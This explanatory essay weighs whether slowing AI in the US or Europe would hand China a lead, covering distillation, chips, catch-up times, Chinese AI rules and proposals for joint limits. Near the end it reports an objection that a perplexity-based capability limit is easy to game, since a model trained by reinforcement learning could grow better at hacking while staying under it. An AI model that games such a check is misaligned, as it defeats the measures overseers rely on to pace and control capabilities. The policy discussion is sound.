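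Chinese companies have looked for ways round the shortage. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from a Washington think tank, lists smuggled chips and remote access to computers abroad. It also accuses Chinese developers of distillation, training a model on a better model's answers. In February, Anthropic said that teams linked to three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Qi notes that the companies have not confirmed all the details, so nobody outside them knows how much distillation helped. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) defends distillation as a widely accepted technique.

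China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States. When American towns refuse data centres, they withhold sites and power, which China can easily supply for itself. China lacks chips, and US federal policy governs their export. A politician worried about the race could probably do more by blocking sales of H200 chips to China than by overruling an Ohio township that refuses a data centre.

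### How much slowing it would take

American data centre construction has not slowed overall so far. Even if opponents eliminated a fifth of American computing power, the US would still have four times as much as China, based on Epoch AI's figures for each country's share in 2025.

Suppose China is eight months behind and keeps its present pace:

- If American progress slowed by 10%, China would need 80 months, or nearly seven years, to draw level.
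- If American progress slowed by half, China would need 16 months.
- If American progress stopped, China would need eight months.

These times are probably too short, because catching up is easier than going first. Chinese companies learn from American models and would have less to learn from if those models stopped improving.

But a lead may matter more than it used to. Qi cites an estimate by the independent evaluator METR that Anthropic's models have been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, most likely because AI now does much of the research. If better models help a company build the next ones sooner, the leader's advantage grows. The United States could then slow down a little with less risk of losing its lead, but if it did lose the lead, it might struggle to get it back. PauseAI's supporters would add that they want to prevent a race in which AI builds better AI.

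### China's own restrictions

China already imposes some rules that Western campaigners are still asking for. Since 1 September 2025, AI-generated text, images, sound and video have had to carry a visible or audible label and a hidden one in the file's data. Since August 2023, companies that offer chatbots to the Chinese public have had to respect intellectual property in their training data, and many must pass a security assessment. The chatbots' output must also uphold "core socialist values". In December 2025 the internet regulator proposed that companion chatbots should remind people to take a break after two hours of use.

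Most of these rules govern what the public sees. The 2023 rules exempt research that a company doesn't offer to the public, so a Chinese company can train a more powerful model in private. Complying with the rules takes developers time and money, but China has no law like the one ControlAI wants.

Chinese people have objected to AI too. In 2023 illustrators sued the social network Xiaohongshu, accusing it of training an image generator on their drawings. In 2024 taxi drivers in Wuhan complained that Baidu's driverless cars were taking their fares. The same year, a Beijing court awarded a voice actor 250,000 yuan (about $35,000) after companies used an AI copy of her voice.

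A national movement in China is much less likely. The government censors online campaigns and bans independent trade unions, and residents can't force a referendum on a data centre. Chinese people also seem to like AI more. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of them said AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans, though the survey was online and its Chinese respondents were richer than the population as a whole.

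So the public probably won't slow AI in China, but the government might. In 2021 it stopped approving new video games for more than eight months, at great cost to its own companies. If China's leaders feared losing control of AI, they could act just as abruptly.

### Would a Chinese lead last?

The Economist supports its warning by claiming that few countries caught up with the first to industrialise. Some evidence supports this. The economist Lant Pritchett estimated that the richest country had about nine times the income per person of the poorest in 1870, and 45 times by 1990.

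Britain industrialised first, but its main rivals caught up. By 1913 the United States had a higher income per person than Britain, and Germany made more than twice as much steel. South Korea was among the world's poorest countries in 1960 and now has roughly Japan's standard of living. Most countries never caught up, but an America that fell behind in AI would be more like Germany in 1880, which had universities, engineers and capital.

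Britain also tried to protect its lead with export controls, banning the export of textile machinery until 1843. But Samuel Slater had already memorised how a cotton mill worked and left for America in 1789. AI methods spread even faster, which is why China is only months behind.

A short lead could still do serious harm. Britain's industrial advantage was temporary, but it lasted long enough to win the First Opium War against China. If China's models became the best at finding flaws in software, a lead of a few months might be enough to hack into many power stations. Anthropic argues that the Chinese Communist Party already uses AI to censor speech, repress dissidents and hack foreign governments. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this argument because it competes with Chinese developers, but people without that interest share the fear.

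Chinese models could also become the most widely used without being the best. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, describes how cheap, downloadable Chinese models attract developers, whose improvements attract more developers. By March, people had built over 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models. Blocking data centres would affect this contest only indirectly, by raising the price of American models.

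### Europe has no lead to lose

American companies have the best models and Chinese companies come next, so a French boycott can't hand China a lead that Europe doesn't have. Europe does risk losing investment and depending on foreign companies for a technology that its hospitals and armies need.

Baulard (2026) warns in *Loi Darcos et IA, vers l'exil des data centers* that the French bill on authors' rights could drive data centres abroad, and wants Europe to agree on a common way to pay authors. A French mayor could reasonably worry about this, but a data centre that moved to Spain would not strengthen China. EU rules also bind Chinese companies that sell in Europe. The paperwork may burden small European developers more than large ones, which is the better argument for the delay Guillou describes.

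Europe influences the AI race most through the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. The Netherlands doesn't let ASML sell those machines to China.

### Which limits would matter

The movement's demands would affect the race very differently:

| Demand | What American companies would lose | Likely effect on the lead |
|---|---|---|
| Payment for training data | Money. At $7 billion a year, it would be about 1% of big tech's AI spending in 2026. | Small |
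| Opt-in for training | Works whose owners refuse | Small if most owners sell, larger if many refuse and Chinese companies use the works anyway |
| A ban in one town | One site | Almost none if the developer builds elsewhere |
| A national moratorium on data centres | New computing power, once current projects are finished | Large if it lasted for years |
| A pause on training more powerful models | The next models | China could draw level in about eight months unless it paused too |

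The China argument is therefore a serious objection to an American pause that China doesn't join, but a weak objection to paying an illustrator or letting residents of Saline Township refuse a data centre.

### Stopping together

The international agreement that PauseAI and ControlAI want would need both the United States and China, which have agreed on small things before. Both signed a declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park in 2023, and a year later Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. At the Paris summit in February 2025, China signed the joint statement but the United States refused.

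Checking a real limit would be much harder. Satellites can spot a data centre big enough to train a leading model, but they can't show what its computers are doing, and better methods keep reducing the number of chips a developer needs. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons and then ran a huge secret programme to make them. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts dozens of strong Chinese developers against three leading American ones, and an agreement would have to bind them all.

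China's interests are also hard to judge. A freeze would stop the United States from pulling further ahead, which Beijing might welcome, but it would also keep China in second place.

Three proposals for joint limits appeared in November 2026. One was the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed on 9 November. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* reports that the agreement sets no deadlines or common risk limits, and that the United States and China did not sign it. Google and Meta also did not sign.

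Two weeks later, UN secretary-general António Guterres asked countries to develop within a year a global framework with independent oversight for managing AI risks, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. He can't compel them to do so, and the United States and China can each veto a binding resolution in the Security Council.

On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise them only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* describes the measure they suggested, perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of ten means that, on average, the model's prediction of the next word is as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely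 words.

On 4 December, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic offered to collaborate but objected to the measure in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He thinks it misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. It would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. A model trained that way could become much better at hacking without getting better at predicting text, and so stay within the limit.

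If American companies alone kept to such a limit, Chinese companies would reach it perhaps eight months later. That would leave some time to persuade Beijing to join, but the United States would be using up its lead in the meantime.
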